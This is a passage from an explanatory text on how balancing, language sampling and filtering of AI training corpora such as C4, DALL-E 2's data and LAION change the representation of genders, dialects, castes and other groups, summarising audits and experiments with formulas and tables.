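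Balancing reduced both the model's general preference for one gender and its link between gender and occupation. The extra work on objects reduced the general preference further but made the link with occupations worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once, which undid some of the progress on occupations. The general preference followed whatever data the model had seen last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, so a developer can correct it in a finished model with little extra training. The link with occupations changed slowly, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, and a short correction at the end left most of it in place. The team therefore recommends balancing from the start.

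The clearest measure of the remaining bias comes from two later models, trained on 10 billion examples with a newer design called SigLIP. The researchers showed each model one man and one woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. An unbiased model would choose each sex half the time. For the most lopsided occupation in one set of face photographs, the model trained on ordinary data split its choices about 69 to 31, and the one trained on balanced data about 65 to 35. Across three sets of photographs, balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the gap. This is a real gain, but most of the bias remained even though the balancing directly targeted the association being tested.

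The balanced CLIP models were better at classifying images but worse at retrieval, which means matching pictures with their captions. Balancing had removed many pictures of people. These matter little for classification tests like ImageNet, which contain few people, but people appear in more than 40% of the pictures in a common retrieval test. With SigLIP and stricter quality control, the loss in retrieval disappeared. Caption retrieval on that test rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, and ImageNet classification rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

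### Languages as strata

For a multilingual model, each language is a stratum, and the amount of available text varies widely. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), a chapter of the World Bank's development atlas. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) notes that languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

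If developers sample text in proportion to what exists, the model hardly sees the small languages. If they sample all languages equally, it reads the same few texts over and over. A common compromise makes each language's share proportional to its amount of text raised to a power below 1:

share of language l = N(l)^α / Σ N(k)^α

N(l) is the amount of text available in language l, and α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 1, each language is sampled in proportion to its available text, and when α is 0, every language gets the same share.

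Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text in one language and 1 billion in another, and can train on 500 billion in total.

| Power α | Small language's share | Passes through the small language's text | Tokens left for the large language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 499.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 3.9 | 496 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 15 | 485 billion |
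| 0.3 | 11.2% | 56 | 444 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 250 | 250 billion |

At a power of 0.3, the small language gets over a hundred times its proportional share, and the model trains on all of that language's text 56 times. Repetition is harmless at first. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, whose balanced models saw some picture-caption pairs twice, cite evidence that seeing an example a second time helps about as much as seeing a new one, provided training is still some way from complete. But over dozens of passes, the model begins to memorise the sentences and learns less from each pass, and the computing time could have gone to new text in the large language.

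The rule has the same form as the best shares in *Representation Matters*, where the power was 1/(p + 1). In those experiments, p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, so the power would be between about 0.65 and 0.98. If languages behave similarly, a developer who wants the lowest average error should boost small languages only mildly. A power of 0.3 makes sense for someone who thinks that serving small languages deserves more than proportional weight.

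The comparison is imperfect because Rolf and colleagues start from a group's share of the population, while the language rule starts from a language's share of the text. The rule therefore treats a language with 200 million speakers but few websites as small. Weighting by speakers would be easy, but it would only repeat the same scarce text more often during training.

Text in other languages can make up for some of the shortage, as the fantasy reviews did for history. Only about 0.1% of the training data for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was Italian. Minerva 7B, a model built in Italy, was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, half of them Italian, according to the language technology company Babelscape. Yet 9colonne's *Foreign AI models outperform Italian counterparts in national culture tests* reports that in a 2025 comparison of models' knowledge of Italy, neither Minerva nor any of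 its Italian rivals scored above 70, while the American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 90.

Fabio Mercorio, one of the researchers behind the test, blamed the difference in scale, since the Italian models had 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the American ones had hundreds of billions. The models also differed in total training data and in the share of it that was Italian, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed. It does show that a large Italian share does not guarantee good performance. A model's error depends on how many examples it was trained on, and a small percentage of an enormous corpus may still be a lot of Italian text.

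### Kinds of text

A developer can also vary the kinds of text within one language. In *What We Learned from Continually Training Minerva*, Moroni, Bonomo and colleagues continued Minerva's training on three mixtures of mathematical, encyclopaedic and copyrighted material. Tamburini went further in *Curated Data does not mean Representative Data when training Large Language Models* (2025), treating types of writing as strata. Since 1998, linguists at the University of Bologna have maintained a reference collection of written Italian in fixed proportions: 38% press, 25% fiction, 12% academic prose, 10% legal and administrative prose, 10% miscellaneous, and 5% internet writing and similar material. Tamburini assembled 11.6 billion tokens in these proportions, trained two small models on them, and compared each with the Minerva model of the same size.

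On ITA-Bench, a set of Italian tests that emphasizes common sense and science, the models trained on the representative corpus did slightly worse than the Minerva models. The smaller model averaged 42.7 against 44.5 for its Minerva counterpart, and the larger one 43.5 against 47.2. Tamburini argues that such questions are a poor measure of how well a model writes, so he had the models produce six kinds of short text, including a news item, a fairy tale and a court judgment. Two other AI models, one of them Gemini, rated the texts from 1 to 5. Gemini rated the smaller model's texts higher than its counterpart's for fluency (2.74 against 2.49) and coherence (2.01 against 1.77). The larger model's texts were also more fluent than its counterpart's, but Gemini rated them lower for relevance to the task (1.95 against 2.34).

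The advantage in fluency is probably real, but it is hard to attribute to representativeness. Tamburini's corpus contained large amounts of published, professionally edited writing, which the open web data behind Minerva lacked, and good prose in any proportions might have had the same effect. The six writing tasks also matched the corpus's six strata one for one, which favoured the models trained on it. The scores come only from AI judges because three linguists who judged 120 texts agreed so poorly on fluency (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.43) that Tamburini left their scores out of the comparison. The AI judges agreed well with each other, but they agreed with the linguists no better than the linguists agreed among themselves.

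### Castes and religions in generated stories

In all these experiments, the models recognise or predict something, or write what the prompt specifies, but a request for a story about a wedding can leave open whose wedding it is. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to generate 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They chose these events because the rituals usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention caste where relevant. The researchers coded every story by hand and compared the results with official population figures.

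The Indian government recognises Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes for affirmative action. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes, which are socially dominant. In the birth stories, General castes exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In the death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were significantly overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

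The researchers also gave the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This changed the castes in the stories unpredictably. In Rajasthan and Odisha, some of these prompts left the General castes underrepresented, while in Uttar Pradesh those castes could still be overrepresented in birth stories by as much as 43 points. The religions in the stories barely changed except in Odisha, where more tribal rituals appeared. Even there, more frequent appearances did not bring more knowledge of the people concerned, as the stories tended to call people "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18% of the caste names for that state were invented.

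Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a group with a modest lead in the training data dominates the output almost completely. If they are right, a developer could double a minority's share of the text without changing the default story, as long as another group remained in the lead.

But they could not inspect OpenAI's training data, and the census is a poor stand-in for it. The General castes may well dominate English-language writing about India as much as they dominated the stories, in which case the model did not amplify the imbalance. The case for amplification is stronger for religion. Muslims make up 14% of India's population, and there is plenty of text by and about them on Wikipedia and elsewhere, so their near-absence from the stories is hard to attribute to missing data.

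Seth and colleagues' explanation, that language models favour whatever is statistically most likely, is incomplete. They used the default setting, at which the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities rather than always taking the most likely one, so any amplification must already be in the probabilities. It could have entered in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to give answers that people prefer, and more varied web text would not undo that. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on several corpora that differ only in how often each caste and religion appears, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did for gender, and to count how often each group appears in its stories before and after those later stages.

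## Filtering offensive text out of web corpora

Filters can unintentionally change a group's share of the data, as oversampling and balancing are meant to. The best-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text that Google researchers built to train the T5 model and that many other developers have since used.

### C4's word blocklist

C4 began as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its makers removed lines without final punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector was less than 99% sure were in English. They also deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". The list came from a search engine project, which used it to keep rude words out of autocomplete suggestions. Wrongly flagging a word there removes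 only one suggestion, whereas in C4 it removed a whole page. Because "sex" is on the list, the rule deletes sexual health advice that uses the word, just as it deletes pornography.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Some of this difference is expected, because a single blocklisted word can remove a document and longer documents have more chances to contain one.

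The team sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

To see which groups the blocklist affected most, Dodge and colleagues took 22 sets of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion and compared how often each set appeared in deleted documents with how often it would have by chance. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link with deletion, though the audit gives no removal rate for documents containing them. The team read a random sample of 50 and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of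 the sample was therefore material the filter was meant to catch. The blocklist removed pornography that distorts how gay people are represented by using their names as labels, but it also removed ordinary writing about their lives.

The audit also reports removal rates by dialect. Web pages seldom reveal who wrote them, so the team inferred dialect from word choice, using a model trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data on where they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for the rest. One reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers also use among themselves, and a word list cannot take account of the speaker. The classification is rough because a model trained on tweets may misjudge longer pages.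 The team also checked by hand how much of the deleted text on sexual orientation was inoffensive, but did not do this for dialect.

### How deletion changes a group's share

A group's share of the text after filtering depends on how much of its own text survives and how much of everyone else's does:

share after(g) = s(g) × k(g) / Σ s(h) × k(h)

Here s(g) is the group's share before filtering, k(g) is the fraction of its text that the filter keeps, and the sum runs over all groups, including g.

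Suppose a group supplies 10% of a corpus, and a filter removes 40% of that group's text but 6% of everyone else's. The group's remaining text is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 of the original corpus, and everyone else's is 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846, so the group's share falls to 0.060 / 0.906, or 6.6%. A much harsher filter that removed 40% of everyone's text would leave the share at 10%, because the share changes only when the removal rates differ. Adding a second, independent filter with the same two rates as the first would lower the share further, to 4.3%.

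A group's share of the corpus understates what it loses to filtering. If filtering removes 40% of the group's examples and the exponent is 0.5, the term for the group's own examples in the error formula of Rolf and colleagues grows by 29%.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the shares in C4 before the blocklist was applied, from the audit's removal rates and final shares.

| Variety of English | Deleted by the blocklist | Estimated share before | Share after |
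|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

African American English was already scarce before the blocklist ran, at only about one document in 900, and the blocklist made it scarcer. The earlier steps may have contributed, since a language detector with a 99% confidence threshold could reject dialects that were rare in its training data. People also write less dialect on web pages than in tweets.

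### Detoxified models and quality filters

A classifier that scores whole passages for toxicity should be subtler than a word list, but it learns from human judgements, which can be biased too. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, less toxic. One trained it further on comments people had labelled harmless. Two steered its word choice as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

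All four detoxification methods reduced toxicity. The team measured their side effects with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. The original GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on African American English that it had on White-aligned English. At the most extreme setting of the other steering method, that ratio approached 400. People who compared the models' continuations also found that the detoxified ones strayed further from the topic when the prompt was in African American English.

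Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. The biased job ratings that Suresh and Guttag describe were also faulty labels.

Quality filters select text that resembles good writing. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 (2020) was a classifier trained to tell books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but each difference was modest. Scores were one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, and also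 where the school was four times as large. The gap between a wholly rural county and a wholly urban one was about seven points, other things being equal. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter affected the score far more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. The filter did not distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones, and it marked down Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. It evidently measured resemblance to the reference texts, which is a poor proxy for quality and favours people who write like journalists.

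### What later pipelines changed

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are obsolete, and developers now do much of their detoxification later in training. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) traces how filtering changed across 55 technical reports on language models and their data. Early developers, such as BERT's, used sources they trusted and did not filter for harm. C4 then filtered pages with a word list, and later teams added toxicity classifiers, as in the open corpus Dolma, or blocked whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in web addresses. These rules are less likely than C4's word list to remove a hospital's page on sexual health, unless its address contains suspicious words.

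Developers have also become less open. C4's makers published their scripts, so outsiders could measure what the blocklist did, but the reports on ten models in the survey, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filter for harmful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, mentions automated filters for sexual content and personal data but gives no removal rates by group. Dolma's makers are an exception, as they checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

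Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. C4's word list deleted 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. It deleted 3.0% of the mentions of women with origins in formerly colonised countries and 1.6% of those of men. The three toxicity classifiers deleted less than 1% of the mentions of any group, but usually a larger share for women than for men.

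Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women scarcer, but the effect is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by the formula, 21.2% after the word list was applied. Some of the loss may be welcome, since the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The method covers only people famous enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and it misses text that refers to a group without naming anyone.

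Two quality filters modelled on GPT-3's deleted far more text. The stricter one removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences' share of the remaining corpus rose by about a quarter.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four filters including C4's word list and Dolma's classifier, reports much larger numbers. It counts only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Among these, the word list flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender terms, 48.5% of those with cisgender terms and 99.3% of those about Central America. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same Central American sentences. These percentages are good evidence of how the filters differ, but they greatly exceed the rates at which the filters would delete text from a whole corpus.

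Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They valued, for instance, practical health information and accounts by people who had experienced abuse. The sample deliberately overrepresented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates the error rate for flagged text in general. It also reflects the views of only two people, who agreed on 85% of their decisions.

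### What filtering achieves and what it costs

The argument for filtering is that models reproduce what is in their training data. It is strongest for material such as images of child abuse or instructions for biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, proposes that developers share filters to remove such material, because none of them gains from keeping it. Whether to filter insults, slurs and sexual content is harder to decide, because a model may need to understand them.

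Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered text. To filter out toxicity, they scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a Google classifier, and deleted those above a chosen threshold. Deleting more documents made the models' output less toxic, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxic text. This matters for the groups that filters are supposed to protect, because online platforms use language models to detect abuse.

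The models also lost some general ability. Deleting the most toxic 5% of C4 lowered their average score on question answering by 0.7%, and deleting the most toxic 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Having less text may explain part of the decline, but not all of it, because deleting the least toxic 8% raised the score by 1.7%. Books were among the most toxic sources in another corpus, the Pile, and removing them all reduced toxic output by about 6% and recognition of toxic text by about 1%.

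Quality filtering improved the models' question answering and their recognition of toxicity, but it made their own writing more toxic. This fits the later finding that such filters delete a larger share of ordinary text than of harmful text.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that deletion alone can make a model less safe. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then taught each model to refuse harmful requests and trained it further on school mathematics, because further training on harmless material is known to weaken refusals. Finally, they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

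| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus mildly harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the material is harmful | 20.0% |

Tagging harmful passages and steering the model away from that tag as it generated text lowered the rate to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues argue that a model never trained on harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. But their strictest filter also removed a lot of harmless text, so its poor result may be weak evidence about the milder filters that most developers use. The gains came from text the researchers added, and they did not test whether any group's share or portrayal changed.

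### Keeping toxic text and steering the model

A more radical proposal is to leave toxic text in. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the text in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture.

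They reason that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share dimensions. In a small trial network, the rare concepts shared most. By this reasoning, if a model is trained on little toxic text, the direction in its internal activity that represents toxicity will overlap with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage them too. More toxic examples should give toxicity a direction of its own. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text slightly better after training on 4chan.

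The researchers then steered the models by picking the 30 components whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text and shifting that activity away from toxicity while the models generated text. They also tried preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

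| Training text | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | Preference tuning | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
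| 10% 4chan | Preference tuning | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, leaving out 4chan text lowered toxicity by 8 points on one test set and 15 on the other. When both models were weakly steered, however, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model, with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen but raised loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which almost doubled perplexity. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. With more 4chan text, it rose again but stayed below that of the C4 model.

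The result for preference tuning matters more in practice because chatbot developers routinely use preference tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained little from the 4chan text (37.6 against 39.3 on ToxiGen). All of these models are tiny by current standards, so 10% may not suit a large one. C4 is also unusually clean, and a typical crawl may already contain enough abuse for a model to learn the concept.

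The 4chan model is the less toxic of the two only while the steering stays on. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep the steering on, but if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can switch it off. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (first edition, 2025) noted that harmful training data sometimes improves safety and sometimes reduces it.

Li and colleagues left out the most important test for minority groups, which is whether the model still handles inoffensive text from and about them. They scored toxicity with Perspective, which Longpre and colleagues also used, both to filter text and to judge the results. If the classifier mistakes dialect or the names of minorities for abuse, a model can lower its toxicity score by avoiding them. Xu and colleagues had already checked for this by measuring perplexity on inoffensive tweets from and about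 minorities. Li and colleagues measured perplexity only on general web text, so the steered 4chan model could be less abusive but worse at understanding African American English.

### What deletion cannot supply

A better filter would have kept more of the African American English in C4, but even a perfect one could not have raised its share much above the roughly 0.11% it had before the blocklist. Giving the surviving documents more weight would not replace the lost ones. For example, the documents on gay life that survive C4's blocklist never use the word "sex", so much of the health advice is missing. A model trained on such text will give worse answers to a group that asks more of its questions about sexual health, even if the group's share of the corpus is restored.

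Filtering also cannot close geographic gaps in a corpus. For every 10,000 pages in C4 hosted in the United States, Dodge and colleagues found about 340 hosted in India and 3 in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites use foreign servers, so the true gap is smaller. *Safety Pretraining* adds about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, but a model produced that text from pages already in the crawl. Such rewriting can explain a lynching postcard to a child, as one published example does, but it cannot supply what Nigerians would have written about their own lives.

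## Filtering images and reweighting what is left

Image generators learn from captioned images, and developers filter them for the same reasons that they filter text. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the training data for DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time. The company measured how its filter had changed the representation of women in the data, then tried to undo the effect by reweighting the remaining images.

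### What the DALL-E 2 filter removed

OpenAI started with hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It trained classifiers to find violent or sexual images and deleted them so that the model wouldn't produce such images, even by accident. It first trained the classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category, then had people label images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong, and retrained the classifiers on those labels. It set the final threshold so that the classifiers would miss very little, even if that meant deleting many harmless images. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can teach a model new things later but can hardly remove what it has already learned. The filtering removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the deleted images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

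OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered images and one on the filtered ones. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended, but sometimes also fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggests two reasons why its filters may have removed more images of women than of men. Even if men and women appear equally often in web images, women may appear more often in sexualised ones, so an accurate filter would still remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have mistaken harmless pictures of women for sexual ones. A count of caption words supported the suspicion that the filters had affected women more, as filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

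If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of the mentions, according to the formula for shares after filtering. This shift is small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. Perhaps the filters removed an unusually large share of the women in business settings, or perhaps the generator exaggerated a modest majority, as Seth and colleagues suspect that language models do with caste and religion. OpenAI published no counts for chief executives, so we can't tell from its account which explanation is right.

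### How the reweighting works

OpenAI explains its reweighting method with an imaginary collection that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Counting each remaining dog twice in training restores the balance. In a real collection, nobody has a list of all the kinds of image that a filter has made rarer, so OpenAI used a classifier to estimate the weights.

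It drew images in equal numbers from the unfiltered and the filtered collection and trained the classifier to tell which collection an image came from. If f is the classifier's probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight in training is

weight = f / (1 − f)

Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from both collections, this ratio estimates how many times more common such images are in the unfiltered collection than in the filtered one. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered collection and 1/3 of the filtered one. For a dog, f is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and the weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For a cat, f is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original even split. An image with an f of 0.8 would get a weight of 4.

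The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that learned the filter's rule exactly would recognise every deleted image but give all the surviving images the same weight, so reweighting would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad kinds of image but not the exact line between what the filter deleted and what it kept. Such a classifier would give extra weight to a harmless beach photograph because it resembles photographs that the filter deleted.

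With the weights applied, the loss for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% loss for "man" became a 1% gain. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in the wrong order here, as its earlier figures make clear.) The weights therefore cut the difference between the two words from 8 percentage points to 2. Captions are an indirect measure, but a reasonable one, since the classifier saw only the images. OpenAI also trained the filtered GLIDE further with the weights. On prompts where OpenAI had found bias, the pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered copy, although it gave no figures for this.

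Reweighting works only on images that remain after filtering. If the filter had deleted every picture of breastfeeding, the classifier would assign such pictures a very large weight, but there would be none left to apply it to. Upweighting other pictures of women could still bring "woman" back to its old frequency, so the caption check would not detect the loss.

Reweighting is also meant only to match the unfiltered collection, in which pictures of chief executives were probably mostly of men. OpenAI said that correcting bias in the original data was a separate and difficult problem. Similar weights could adjust the data to match a different target, such as the balance between men and women that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues aimed for, but somebody would have to choose that target.

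OpenAI later reduced some of the remaining bias by changing how DALL-E 2 handled prompts, not by changing the training data. The update applied to prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the update.

For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more training data and, OpenAI says, reduced the model's bias against generating women. An early version tended to show people who were white, young and female. OpenAI then had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people, which can change who appears in a picture but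 doesn't change what the model has learned about them. The rewriting also sometimes added people to scenes where the user hadn't asked for any.

### Hate and racial bias in LAION

Outsiders can't inspect DALL-E 2's training data, but they can study the collections of LAION, a non-profit group that publishes links to captioned web images. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on these collections. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of the later LAION-5B, has about 2 billion. LAION took both from Common Crawl, used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image, and deleted pairs that scored below a threshold. The threshold was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en.

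Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one. It flagged 0.298% of the captions in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger as hateful, targeted or aggressive. The rate is 15% higher in the larger collection, an increase of about five captions in 10,000. The paper's figure of 12% is more cautious because it allows for sampling error. The increase could come from the looser threshold or from worse parts of the web, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

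LAION also scored each picture for sexual and other unsafe content. The classifier still rated 0.24% of captions as probably hateful among pictures below the recommended cut-off, compared with 6.25% among those above it. Some inoffensive pictures had captions about sexual violence against women. DALL-E 2's filters also checked only images, so they could have missed captions like these. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both images and captions.

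A second audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested models trained on the two collections. It used portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. For each portrait, the models had to choose one of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several animals. The table shows how often three model designs chose "criminal" for Black and white men. ViT-L-14 is the largest of the three.

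| Model | Black men, 400 million pairs | Black men, 2 billion pairs | White men, 400 million pairs | White men, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |
| ViT-L-14 | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |

With more data, the large model labeled far more men as criminals, while the two smaller models labeled fewer. The gap between Black and white men grew in two of the three models. In ViT-B-32, one of those two, it rose from 10 points to 46 because the label became much rarer for white men than for Black men.

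In the large model, "criminal" rose by 65 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by about as much, so most of the increase came from one insulting label replacing another. "Human being" rose by 1 point for Black men and 50 for Asian men, and fell by 2 for white men. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels, wording or models could reverse the results. The audit is good evidence that these models link faces with crime, and do so more for some groups, but weak evidence that a larger dataset strengthens the link.

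Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the data more directly in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using software to find people in the entire collection and label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million of them. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. How often each gender appeared alongside a given category in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on it. Balancing the data would not necessarily remove that much of the bias, and in experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues it removed much less.

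The ethnicity labels are rough. Two people who checked 648 images agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the software (0.654 versus 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Nobody disputes that some material should be removed. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. LAION's own safety classifier had failed to flag some of them. LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023. It later republished LAION-5B with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). No group needs such images to be fairly represented, so a filter that removes them is easy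 to justify even if it also deletes some harmless pictures.

### English-only data and quality filters

Most of what developers delete from image collections is harmless. They remove non-English captions and image-caption pairs that seem mismatched, because models trained on the rest do better on standard tests. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audits a filter for mismatched pairs, using 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs that CLIP scores highest for how well the caption matches the image.

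The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions and raised English from about 36% of the data to 57%. It removed a larger share of pairs from websites with non-Western country domains than from Western ones, and it removed captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than captions naming other groups. Among pictures in which face software found exactly one face, women's share fell from 41% to 38%. But the filter did not disadvantage every minority. Among the same pictures, it was most likely to keep those that software classed as showing Black people and least likely to keep those classed as showing Asian people.

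CLIP learned mainly from English captions, which explains part of this. Some groups' pictures may also come from websites with worse captions, in which case even an unbiased filter would remove more of them. Hong and colleagues could not separate the two causes. The filter also does not reliably remove sexual material. Of 211 sexually explicit captions that had passed DataComp's safety filter, 11 also passed this one.

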